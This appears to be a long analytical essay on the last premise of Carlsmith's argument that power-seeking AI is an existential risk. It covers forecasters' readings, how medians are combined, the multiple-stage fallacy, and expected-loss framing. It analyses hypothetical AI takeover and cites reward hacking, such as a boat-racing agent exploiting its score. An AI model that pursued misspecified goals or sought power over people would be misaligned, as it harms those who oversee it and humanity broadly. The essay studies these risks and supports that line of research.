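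Two non-experts seem to have been unsure which reading to use. One gave the final premise 20% and recorded the overall risk as "20% or around 0%". The 20% repeats the answer to the final premise, and "around 0%" fits the product of all six answers, which is about 0.0002%. The other answered the final premise with "<.5% or 5%". The data that Good Judgment first sent had 0.01% for several of this person's answers, but Carlsmith replaced them because he thought the written review supported different ones.

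Some of the low answers don't look like misunderstandings. The totals of AI Experts 1, 5 and 7 roughly match the products of their six answers, so they at least treated the final figure as one factor in the total. AI Expert 1 gave disempowerment and catastrophe 0.1% each. Read literally, the second figure means that if AI systems permanently took power from nearly everyone, the chance of an existential catastrophe would be one in a thousand. That is extremely confident, given that the AI systems in this scenario have already caused a trillion dollars of damage. It seems more likely that this forecaster multiplied the numbers correctly but did not imagine that the takeover had already happened when answering the last question.

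### The wording of the question

The final question, like the five before it, began "By 2070". Forecasters had to assume the earlier premises and judge whether "this disempowerment would constitute an existential catastrophe". The date suits a question about whether a certain kind of AI system will exist, but it fits the final question badly because there is no particular year in which an outcome becomes drastically worse than what humanity could have had.

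Carlsmith meant the 2070 date to apply to the loss of power. But a forecaster used to questions with deadlines could reasonably have taken it to mean that the catastrophe also had to be complete by then. Suppose AI systems take over in 2060. A forecaster who equates existential catastrophe with extinction might think there is a 90% chance that humans eventually die out as a result, but only a 30% chance that they do so by 2070. That forecaster would answer 30% with the deadline and 90% without it.

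The word "constitute" also matters. The final premise concerns whether the disempowerment, given everything that comes with it, would itself count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who read "constitute" as "lead to" would instead try to predict a further event, such as mass killing, and might judge it improbable.

The copy of the survey that Aschenbrenner filled in asks for rough probabilities on "imprecisely operationalized claims", to get only a loose sense of what the reviewer thinks. That is reasonable for a philosopher who is also writing pages of comments, but it works less well when the answers are combined into a median. A median of 40% doesn't show whether people disagreed about one question or interpreted it differently and so answered several.

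The group also found the condition very unlikely. The final medians for the first five premises multiply to about a 0.5% chance that misaligned systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. A typical forecaster therefore had to imagine a world they had just given reasons not to expect, and decide what else would be different in it. If they change as little as possible, they may picture today's institutions still working and AI systems that are not very hostile, which makes the takeover look survivable. If they ask what could have overcome all the obstacles they had in mind, they may picture something far more frightening.

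The 40% is therefore weak evidence that superforecasters expect life under AI rule to be tolerable. Some of them probably do. But the gap in the middle of the first answers, the inconsistent totals and the misplaced deadline all suggest that part of the disagreement was about what the question meant. Separate questions would have shown how large that part was. Forecasters could have estimated how likely humans were to be extinct by 2200 if AI systems took permanent control in 2060, and how likely any survivors were to be comfortable. They could then have made a value judgment about whether comfort without power would itself be a drastic loss.

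### A question with a later deadline

One of the project's extra questions avoids some of these difficulties. Forecasters estimated the probability that, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity will by 2200 have gone extinct or had its future potential drastically curtailed because it lost control of AGI. Their final median was 6%.

This wording makes clear that the answer can be yes even if humanity survives, and it allows 130 years after 2070 for the consequences to appear. The group gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, so the two medians imply about a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by then and a loss of control leads to such an outcome by 2200. That is more than twice their 1% estimate for Carlsmith's six premises.

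The two results are hard to compare directly. The group gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, twice its figure for AGI. Carlsmith notes that the two figures are technically consistent because the definitions differ, but leaves open whether they differ enough to justify the gap. The AGI question is also broader, since it doesn't require a trillion dollars of earlier damage or any of the other intermediate steps.

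Later work gives some support to the idea that deadlines matter. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compared people concerned about AI with sceptics and found substantial evidence that the two groups disagreed less about the risk when they considered longer periods. A sceptical forecast for 2070 may partly reflect a belief that events will move slowly.

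But the 6% does not show what the group thought of the final premise, because it combines the chance of losing control with the chance that the loss would be catastrophic. If the group put the second chance at 40%, the 6% implies a 15% chance of losing control, but if they put it at 95%, the chance of losing control is a little over 6%.

### Why Carlsmith changed his mind only a little

Carlsmith reported moving somewhat, but not far, towards the superforecasters' overall view of the risk. The written arguments he had read so far had not changed his mind much. He was unsure how far to defer to numbers alone when the arguments behind them did not persuade him, especially on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a proven record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider AI less dangerous than he does.

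He had another reason not to defer to the superforecasters on the final premise. He regards it as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, on which good forecasters have no special authority. This is a fair reply to anyone who would simply replace his 95% with their 40%, but it gives no further support for his own figure. He said in 2021 that he had not thought about it very much.

He did accept that the results should count for something. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, then lower ones have to make him less worried, by an amount that depends on how surprising they are. An invented example shows why. Suppose someone puts the total risk at 10%, thinks there is an 80% chance that the superforecasters will come out lower, and would move to 14% if they didn't. For these beliefs to be consistent, the 10% must equal the average of where the person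 expects to end up:

0.8 × x + 0.2 × 14% = 10%,

so x is 9%. Because the person expected low numbers, getting them lowers the estimate by only one percentage point. Carlsmith had made no explicit forecast of the results, but he thinks he would have considered low numbers more likely than high ones. He adds that financial markets and academic economists don't seem to expect AI to cause explosive growth soon either, and that this combined evidence has made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning.

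How much weight the forecasts deserve also depends on how much thought went into them. Carlsmith wrote that superforecasters generally reach lower figures than he does "even after engaging in some depth with the arguments". A participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament disputed this in a comment, saying that most superforecasters in that tournament had not engaged in any depth and that the commenter's own subgroup had hardly argued at all. That complaint concerns a different project from Good Judgment's, whose original 21 forecasters each reviewed a long report, much more than many forecasters do before giving a number. It is less clear how closely the people who joined later had studied it.

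### What a forecasting record can show

A record of accurate predictions is evidence of useful habits, such as checking how often similar things have happened before and changing one's mind by the right amount. Carlsmith suspects that much of the disagreement about AI risk is over how to weigh the considerations, not which ones exist, and he thinks this weighing may be where good forecasters have their greatest advantage. They might be better than he is at judging whether governments would respond to a trillion dollars of damage. Parts of the final premise also require this kind of judgment, such as whether a system that no longer needed people would leave them enough land to live on.

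Such a record exists only because the questions had answers. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the answer is yes and 0.16 if it is no, and over hundreds of questions the average separates good forecasters from bad ones.

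People may not agree on whether the final premise came true. Suppose AI systems have taken over and people live comfortably on Earth without any say in what happens elsewhere. A judge who thinks humanity has lost almost everything would mark the premise true, while one who thinks a flourishing planet is most of what matters would mark it false. They could agree on every fact and still rank the same forecasters in opposite orders. The forecasters also had little incentive to be careful, because a conditional forecast is scored only if its condition comes true, and they thought this one almost certainly would not.

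Long-term questions, such as whether humans are extinct in 2200, will have definite answers, but a track record on them would take centuries to build. Until then, anyone who trusts superforecasters on these questions is assuming that skill at predicting the next few years carries over to much longer periods and to unprecedented events. Waiting would never produce a similar record for the value judgment in the final premise, because the people checking the forecasts would have to make the same judgment themselves.

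## What a separate final premise does to the total

Carlsmith's first five credences multiply to 5.4%, his probability that misaligned systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. His 95% for the catastrophe premise lowers this only to 5.1%. Replacing that 95% with the superforecasters' 40% gives 2.2%, which is less than half his total but still within the 1% to 10% range over which his own estimate varied with his mood.

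| First five figures from | Chance of disempowerment | Final premise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5.4% | 95% (Carlsmith) | 5.1% |
| Carlsmith | 5.4% | 40% (superforecasters) | 2.2% |
| Superforecasters' medians | 0.52% | 95% (Carlsmith) | 0.50% |
| Superforecasters' medians | 0.52% | 40% (superforecasters) | 0.21% |

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022 without saying which premises had changed. If the total were exactly 10% and the final premise were still 95%, the probability of disempowerment would be about 10.5%. Replacing the 95% with 40% would lower the total to 4.2%.

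### Where the two chains separate

The next table multiplies the credences one premise at a time. The last column divides Carlsmith's running product by the superforecasters'.

| After premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' medians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| 2. Incentives | 52% | 72% | 0.7 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 21% | 42% | 0.5 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 14% | 10% | 1.3 |
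| 5. Disempowerment | 5.4% | 0.52% | 10 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 5.1% | 0.21% | 25 |

After four premises, Carlsmith and the superforecasters have almost the same cumulative probability. The superforecasters think it twice as likely as Carlsmith does that the world will reach the point where dangerous systems are tempting to deploy, but they offset this by giving a lower probability that the systems will do a trillion dollars of damage. Nearly all of the final gap comes from the last two premises, where Carlsmith's figures are 8 times and 2.4 times theirs, a combined factor of 19.

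The disagreement about disempowerment is the larger of the two, but the number of percentage points each accounts for depends on the order in which one changes the figures. Starting from Carlsmith's 5.1%, using only the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe lowers the total by 3 points, and using only their figure for disempowerment lowers it by 4.5. After adopting their 5% for disempowerment, changing the final premise lowers the total by less than 0.4 of a point because the total is already so small, but it still divides the total by 2.4. Ratios are better for comparing the steps because they are the same in any order.

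New arguments could also raise the total much more through the disempowerment premise than through the final one. Raising Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment to 100% would multiply his total by 2.5, while raising his probability for the final premise to 100% would increase the total by only about 5%.

### Medians that do not multiply

The superforecasters' median estimate that all six premises are true was 1%, almost five times the 0.21% obtained by multiplying their medians for the individual premises. Carlsmith reported the multiplied figures in a footnote: about 10% for a trillion dollars of damage, 0.5% for disempowerment and 0.2% for catastrophe. He noted that the last figure differs somewhat from the group's stated total but did not explain why.

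Part of the explanation may be purely mathematical. Suppose three forecasters answer two questions, and each of them multiplies correctly:

| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| C | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The two medians multiply to 4%, but the median of the products is 18%, even though nobody made a mistake. Taking the median for each question separately loses the information about who gave which answer, so the medians together may not match any one person's answers. With other invented numbers, the product of the medians can be higher than the median of the products.

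In Good Judgment's project, the medians of the first answers, from September 2022, multiply to 0.9%, which is higher than the median total of 0.3%. By May 2023 the order had reversed, with the medians multiplying to 0.2% and a median total of 1%. The group's concern therefore fell to about a quarter of its earlier level as measured by the multiplied medians, but more than tripled as measured by the totals people stated. The group's membership changed between the rounds, and some people's totals didn't match their own six answers, so arithmetic is unlikely to explain all of the discrepancy.

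We therefore can't work backwards from the 1% to the superforecasters' estimate for the final premise. Dividing 1% by their 0.52% for the first five premises gives 192%, which is too high to be a probability. The 0.21% is useful for comparing steps, but it may not be anyone's forecast.

### Merging the later steps

Using fewer premises can avoid some of these problems. In the three-premise version in his appendix, Carlsmith assigns 65% to feasibility, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to a merged premise for the last three steps, which multiply to 4.55%. He lowered alignment difficulty from 40% to 35% because the short version doesn't assume strong incentives to build the systems, and without such incentives a flawed system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy.

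Carlsmith's separate figures for the three merged steps multiply to 24.7%, so his merged figure of 20% is a little low. The short argument also requires fewer things to be true than the long one, so its total should be at least as high, but it is slightly lower. A merged figure of about 23% would have made the totals match. The difference is probably due to rounding, and Carlsmith regards differences of this size as noise. He tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions, and he admits that restating the argument does little to prevent bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. The agreement between the two totals is therefore weak evidence that using six steps did not distort the original total.

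A better reason to merge the last two steps in particular is that people draw the line between them in different places. Someone who counts every loss of human influence as disempowerment might give it a 40% chance, and then a 25% chance that it is catastrophic. Someone who counts only the terrible cases might say 10% and then 100%. Both estimates imply a 10% chance of a takeover that ruins the future, so both people would give the same answer if asked only about that outcome. With that single question, Aschenbrenner would not have had to decide whether to count subtle disempowerment in the fifth premise.

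But the merged 10% would hide a disagreement if the first person really expected three-quarters of takeovers to be tolerable and the second thought tolerable takeovers impossible. Carlsmith argues more generally that using very few premises can hide how many separate things have to be true. He also thinks it might be valuable to expand the argument into many more premises, to bring out requirements that the six still hide.

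A reader can estimate the probability of a ruinous takeover both directly and in two steps, then compare the results. Suppose someone first puts 30% on a ruinous takeover, given high-impact failures. They then put 40% on any takeover, given those failures, and 50% on a takeover being ruinous if it happens, which gives 20%. Since P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B | A) by definition, at least one of the three answers has to change. Deciding which one is a good way to find out whether the person considered the possibility of a tolerable takeover when they gave the original 30%.

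### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics also object more generally to long chains of premises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his account, then argues against him. Yudkowsky identifies three problems that Carlsmith acknowledged in his own method: later probabilities that aren't properly conditional, other routes to the same outcome, and a reluctance to give high probabilities.

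Yudkowsky illustrates the failure to condition later stages on earlier ones with the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his existing beliefs about Trump and the country, rather than the beliefs he would hold after seeing Trump win the earlier stages. Even people who know they should make this adjustment tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen.

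Reluctance to give high probabilities distorts the total more as premises are added. Someone who refuses to put more than 90% on any premise can reach a total of at most 73% with three premises and 53% with six, however strong the evidence is, so a sceptic who wants a low total has a reason to keep adding premises.

Yudkowsky's worst example was jefftk's own estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death so that they might one day be revived) would work. jefftk replies that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote said. For instance, he had thought a simulation of him was unlikely to be too expensive to run, because a world able to run one would probably have very cheap computers. He couldn't find another route to revival with more than a fraction of a percent chance of working. He concedes that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages vividly enough, and that the many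 "other" categories in his first attempt added up to a 75% chance of failure. But he had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand how high the estimate would need to be for him to sign up.

He thinks the method is good in general. Businesses often estimate what share of visitors will become customers by estimating each step on the way. He says this does much better than guessing the final share directly, but he gives no figures. Businesses can also compare their estimates with what thousands of visitors do and correct any wrong steps. Nobody can do that for an AI takeover, so success with customers doesn't show that people can estimate Carlsmith's later premises well.

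### Soares's version and Carlsmith's replies

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares turns the complaint into a formula. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a total of around

1 / 2^n.

At 50% each, six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of these two figures (the square root of their product), and Soares fears that it reflects the number of steps more than the evidence. The coincidence is suggestive but doesn't prove much. Carlsmith's six credences range from 40% to 95%, and someone who was defaulting to 50% would not have given 80% and 95% to two of them.

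Soares thinks that if the first few stages come true, some underlying cause is probably pushing all of them in the same direction, so the probabilities of the later stages ought to be extreme. His main estimate used three premises and came to 77%, but he also chose quick figures for all six, to the nearest 5%: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. These multiply to about 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy either. The final 100% is his separate figure for the catastrophe premise, and it is higher than any other reviewer's.

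Carlsmith answered that some arguments do need many things to be true. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, he thinks it is right to multiply the probabilities. The skill is in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. If one underlying cause drives several steps, such as Trump being a much better campaigner than people thought, that cause should be its own premise. He suggested that a rapid take-off and general incompetence in society's response might link his own premises, but he saw no inherent reason for the difficulty of alignment to be correlated with when powerful AI arrives.

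Soares argued that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. Carlsmith partly conceded this point about the fifth premise, saying he had been considering a revision to reflect a closer link between the two capabilities. The revision would raise his 40% estimate for the fifth premise but would not change the final premise.

Carlsmith's appendix also restates the argument in terms of what has to go right, which gives a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares didn't find this reassuring. Humanity escapes if any one of the six premises is false, so the same reluctance to give extreme answers pushes the chance of survival up, towards 63 in 64. He wanted an argument in which survival requires several things at once. He gave an example, with illustrative numbers that were not his own estimates, in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare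 (50%), an alignment problem that turns out fairly easy (75%) and a competent, safety-conscious research culture (60%). Together these give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem in less than 20 years.

Lifland made a similar criticism in his review, borrowing the idea of a "win condition" from board games. He thought Carlsmith's premises lead people to ask whether a particular system will disempower humanity, when they should ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody will deploy such a system. The number of developers matters because if 20 of them each have an independent 5% chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Carlsmith agreed that reaching a win condition is important and that he could have emphasised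 it more. But he thought estimating the chance of a nearly ideal future would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing aligned AI or settling for a mediocre future without any catastrophe.

### Whether the charge applies to a near-certain value premise

Most of this criticism has little force against Carlsmith's own use of the final premise. If he was reluctant to go above 95%, and should have said 99.9%, the extra premise lowered his total by about a twentieth. An existential catastrophe also can't bypass this premise. Carlsmith told Soares that practically every story of this kind of catastrophe involves full disempowerment that is catastrophic. Lifland's point about the number of developers doesn't apply to this premise either, because having more developers makes a takeover more likely without making any given takeover worse.

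The problem of conditioning on the first five premises applies to only part of the final one. A reader has to imagine what kind of AI systems would have taken power, and could easily imagine them too much like today's. But a reader can decide now, just as well as after a takeover, whether a galaxy without people would be a loss, and imagining the first five premises vividly wouldn't settle that question.

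The objection is more serious for a figure of 40%, which cuts the probability left by the first five premises by three-fifths. Few of the superforecasters' first answers were near the middle of the range, but if some forecasters didn't fully assume the earlier premises, their doubts about a takeover reduced the total twice.

A list of ways to be wrong can also push an estimate too high. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, an essay whose title describes its claim, sets out the multiple-stage fallacy and then turns to the opposite kind of argument, in which any one of several events is enough. The optimistic case about AI rule has this form, since it offers four routes to a good future: convergence on good values, cooperation, conscious enjoyment and partly human values. If someone gives each of these a 20% chance, and treats them as independent and each as sufficient,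 the final premise gets

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41%.

That is almost exactly the superforecasters' median, though there is no evidence that they reached it this way. Under the same assumptions, Carlsmith's 95% requires giving each route a probability of only about 1.3%. Both assumptions are doubtful. For example, conscious systems might live in misery, so consciousness alone wouldn't be enough. Still, concessions to optimism that look modest can together bring a near-certain premise below 50%, so it matters how much of the lost value each route would restore.

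Carlsmith has the opposite worry from Soares. Apart from any single premise, his whole picture seems to him "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also says he is probably biased because he mostly discusses these questions with friends and colleagues who are concerned about AI risk. Splitting the argument into steps helps guard against a story that is persuasive only as a whole.

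### Arguments that stop at disempowerment

An argument might leave out the final premise if it is nearly certain. Dung does this in his paper on near-term disempowerment. He argues that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, that incentives and failures of coordination mean people will build it if they can, that some of it will be misaligned, and that the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. He concludes that if AI is capable of this and tries, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

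Dung gives human extinction as an example of disempowerment and says that the conclusion has "immense moral and prudential significance". This is a safer claim than Carlsmith's last premise. People with very different views about unborn generations and conscious machines can agree that permanently losing control of the world would matter enormously, even if some of them think it would turn out well. But the claim gives no way to compare the loss of control with an asteroid or an engineered pandemic, and readers who care about the long-term future have to supply the missing step themselves.

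Dung also infers in one step that AI will disempower humanity if it is capable of doing so and tries, whereas Carlsmith discusses this step at length. If "capable" means only that AI could win, people or rival systems might stop it, and the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means that AI would win against any resistance, the conclusion follows, but the first premise becomes much harder to establish. An argument with fewer steps therefore doesn't necessarily rely on fewer assumptions.

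Other summaries mention both outcomes without separating them. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes the argument as claiming that artificial agents will seek power, "thereby disempowering humanity and causing an existential catastrophe". This is a fair summary of the conclusion, and it suits a paper about whether mathematical theorems support the claim that agents will seek power. But a reader who met the argument only in this form might not notice that "and" joins a forecast to a value judgment.

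### What Hadshar's review offers for the final claim

Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims. She reviewed the literature, interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, and compiled a database of examples. She acknowledges that none of the six was a sceptic.

In her review of misalignment and power-seeking, she found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, as when a program in a boat-racing game circled for points instead of finishing the race. She found the evidence more speculative for systems that learn the wrong goal in training and pursue it elsewhere. She thought the theoretical case for power-seeking was fairly strong, but in 2023, before the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, she knew of no convincing example outside toy environments.

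She offers no evidence for the final claim, which is outside the scope she set, as is the claim that power-seeking would lead to disempowerment. An appendix briefly discusses other matters beyond the main review, such as whether AI systems have goals and know that they are AI systems, but it doesn't discuss either of these claims. She comes closest when she remarks that if misaligned systems sought power successfully and systematically, "the result could be existential".

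This is a reasonable way to limit a review, but it affects how to read her conclusion that nobody can confidently rule out existential risk from misaligned power-seeking. She didn't review the final premise, so a reader could accept all her findings and still put it at 40%, or at 5%.

Some of that evidence bears indirectly on the final premise, because it shows what happens when a capable system pursues a goal that only resembles the intended one. The boat scored many points but achieved nothing the race's designers cared about. A health-care system that Hadshar describes failed less completely. Its designers trained it to predict the cost of patients' care, and because less money is spent on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients. Cost is a biased measure of illness, but it is still related to it. A future organised around a goal like the boat's might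 be worthless, while one organised around a goal like the health-care system's might be unjust but still contain a good deal of value.

Hadshar also cites experiments in which more capable agents, given a badly specified goal, departed further from the intended goal than less capable agents did, sometimes abruptly. If that pattern continued, the systems strong enough to take over would be among those whose goals had diverged most. This is a reason to expect large losses, but the evidence comes from much simpler systems and does not address the value judgment.

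### Expected loss in place of a threshold

The boat and the health-care system suggest that a takeover could destroy nearly all of the future's value or only some of it. The catastrophe premise turns this range into a yes or a no. An alternative is to multiply the chance of disempowerment by the average share of value that it would destroy. If L is the share lost and t is the threshold for a catastrophe, the two methods are

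P(catastrophe) = P(disempowerment) × P(L > t | disempowerment)

Expected loss = P(disempowerment) × E[L | disempowerment].

Suppose disempowerment is equally likely to destroy 90% or 40% of the value that humanity would otherwise have achieved, and that an existential catastrophe has to destroy more than 80%. The final premise then gets 50%. The expected loss, given disempowerment, is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%.

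With Carlsmith's 5.4% estimate for disempowerment, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 2.7% and the expected loss is 3.5% of the future's value. Lowering the threshold for an existential catastrophe to 30% would double the chance of one, and raising it to 95% would reduce that chance to zero. Neither change would affect the expected loss.

The same credence in the final premise is compatible with a wide range of expected losses. If a takeover can destroy anything from nothing to everything, and the threshold for catastrophe is 80%, the expected loss is lowest when every catastrophe only just passes the threshold and every other takeover does no harm. It is highest when catastrophes destroy everything and the other takeovers fall just short of the threshold.

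| Final premise | Expected loss, given disempowerment | Multiplied by 5.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76% to 99% | 4.1% to 5.4% |
| 40% | 32% to 88% | 1.7% to 4.8% |

The ranges overlap, so a forecaster who answers 40% could, without contradiction, expect disempowerment to destroy more than Carlsmith expects. Such a forecaster would think that most takeovers fall just short of existential catastrophe. Probably few of the superforecasters thought that, but their answers don't rule it out.

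All outcomes beyond the threshold also count the same. Suppose disempowerment has a 90% chance of destroying 90% of the future's value and a 10% chance of leading to vast and lasting misery, a loss three times as large as extinction. The expected loss is 111% of the future's value. This is far worse than a certain loss of 81%, but the final premise would have a probability of 100% in both cases.

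Estimating expected loss requires judging how much one future is worth as a fraction of another, which is harder than judging whether a loss is drastic. The estimate also depends on how good the future would have been without a takeover in the worlds where one happens. Suppose the human future is worth 50 units on average, but only 20 in worlds where people are careless enough to lose control of their machines. A 65% loss in those worlds is 13 units, whereas applying the same percentage to the average would give 32.5. The threshold method also needs this baseline, but a rough estimate is more likely to be enough to decide whether the loss is drastic.

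### Which decisions each figure suits

The probability of disempowerment suits people who want to prevent a loss of control regardless of its consequences. A government that answers to its present citizens could use this probability to decide how much to spend on monitoring AI systems or on plans for shutting them down, without needing a theory about distant generations. It is also the right figure for anyone who objects to a takeover mainly because people did not consent to it.

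People can compare the probability of existential catastrophe with estimates of other dangers made in the same terms. They can also use it to apply a rule that sets a limit, such as a ban on any project with more than a one in a thousand chance of destroying humanity's potential. They would need to agree on the limit, and with Carlsmith's figures the result under this rule would be the same whether the final premise was 95% or 40%.

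Expected loss is better for dividing money between ways of reducing the harm. In the earlier example, disempowerment destroys either 90% or 40% of the future's value. One programme would make disempowerment a tenth less likely. Another would not prevent any takeovers but would reduce the loss from the milder ones from 40% to 20%, perhaps by training AI systems to keep some concern for people even if other safeguards fail.

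| | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 5.4% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Fewer takeovers | 4.9% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Milder takeovers | 5.4% | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The second programme is the better of the two by expected loss, even though it looks useless by the first two measures because it neither prevents a takeover nor moves one across the threshold.

However, expected loss can mislead a cautious decision-maker. A certain loss of 3.5% of the future's value and a 3.5% chance of losing all of it have the same expected loss, but many people would accept the certain loss to avoid the risk of losing everything. The probability of existential catastrophe distinguishes the two cases, since it is zero in the first and 3.5% in the second.
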